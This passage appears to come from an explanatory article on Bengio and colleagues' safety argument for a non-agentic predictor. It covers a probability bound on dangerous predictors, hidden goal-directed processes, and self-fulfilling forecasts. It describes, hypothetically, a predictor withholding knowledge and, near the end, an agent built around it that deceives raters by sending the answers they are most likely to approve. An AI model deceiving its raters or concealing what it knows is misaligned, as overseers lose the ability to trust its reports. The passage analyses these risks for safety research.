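The design would also treat approval as evidence. If raters approved of the medical assistant's answer, the record would be "these raters approved". The predictor could attribute the approval to the drug working, or to the raters not having seen the trial in which it failed. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting sources must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

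### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might still happen to produce a predictor that steers events. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

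They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plan could succeed only when 20 independent safety checks all failed, and each failed 5% of the time, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10²⁶. But if one mistaken belief could make all 20 fail together, the chance could be far higher. They also argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful effects. The theorem assumes a limit on *C* without proving it, so the strength of the guarantee depends on evidence about real training that nobody has yet.

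The guarantee also compares the predictor with the best conclusion from its data, not with the truth. If the data omit a trial in which a drug failed, an honest predictor may assign a high probability to the claim that the drug works. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their safety claim.

They also discuss the objection that a predictor may contain a hidden goal-directed process that training never rewarded. They reply that such a process would have to distort many safety estimates consistently, which should be rare, but they don't rule it out. Another objection is that the predictor may know things it can't express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the approach, Bengio accepts that the predictor may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie.

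Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail by prompting depositors to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may keep them calm. Either forecast would come true, so they can't be ranked by accuracy. In LawZero's design, the separate program chooses between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect. The design gives the predictor no incentive to favor either outcome, but the people who write the rules still influence what happens.

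A system without a motive can also corrupt a reference. If people come to believe one predictor's answers, their later statements will repeat its mistakes, and developers may add those statements to the data for the next predictor. Recording who said what helps only if the records show where those people got their beliefs.

The safety argument covers only the predictor, not agents that people build around it. A company could connect the predictor to a program that uses it to find the answer raters are most likely to approve, then sends them that answer. Unless the company also programmed this system to withhold misleading answers, the system could deceive raters very effectively, even though the predictor had no goal of deceiving them.
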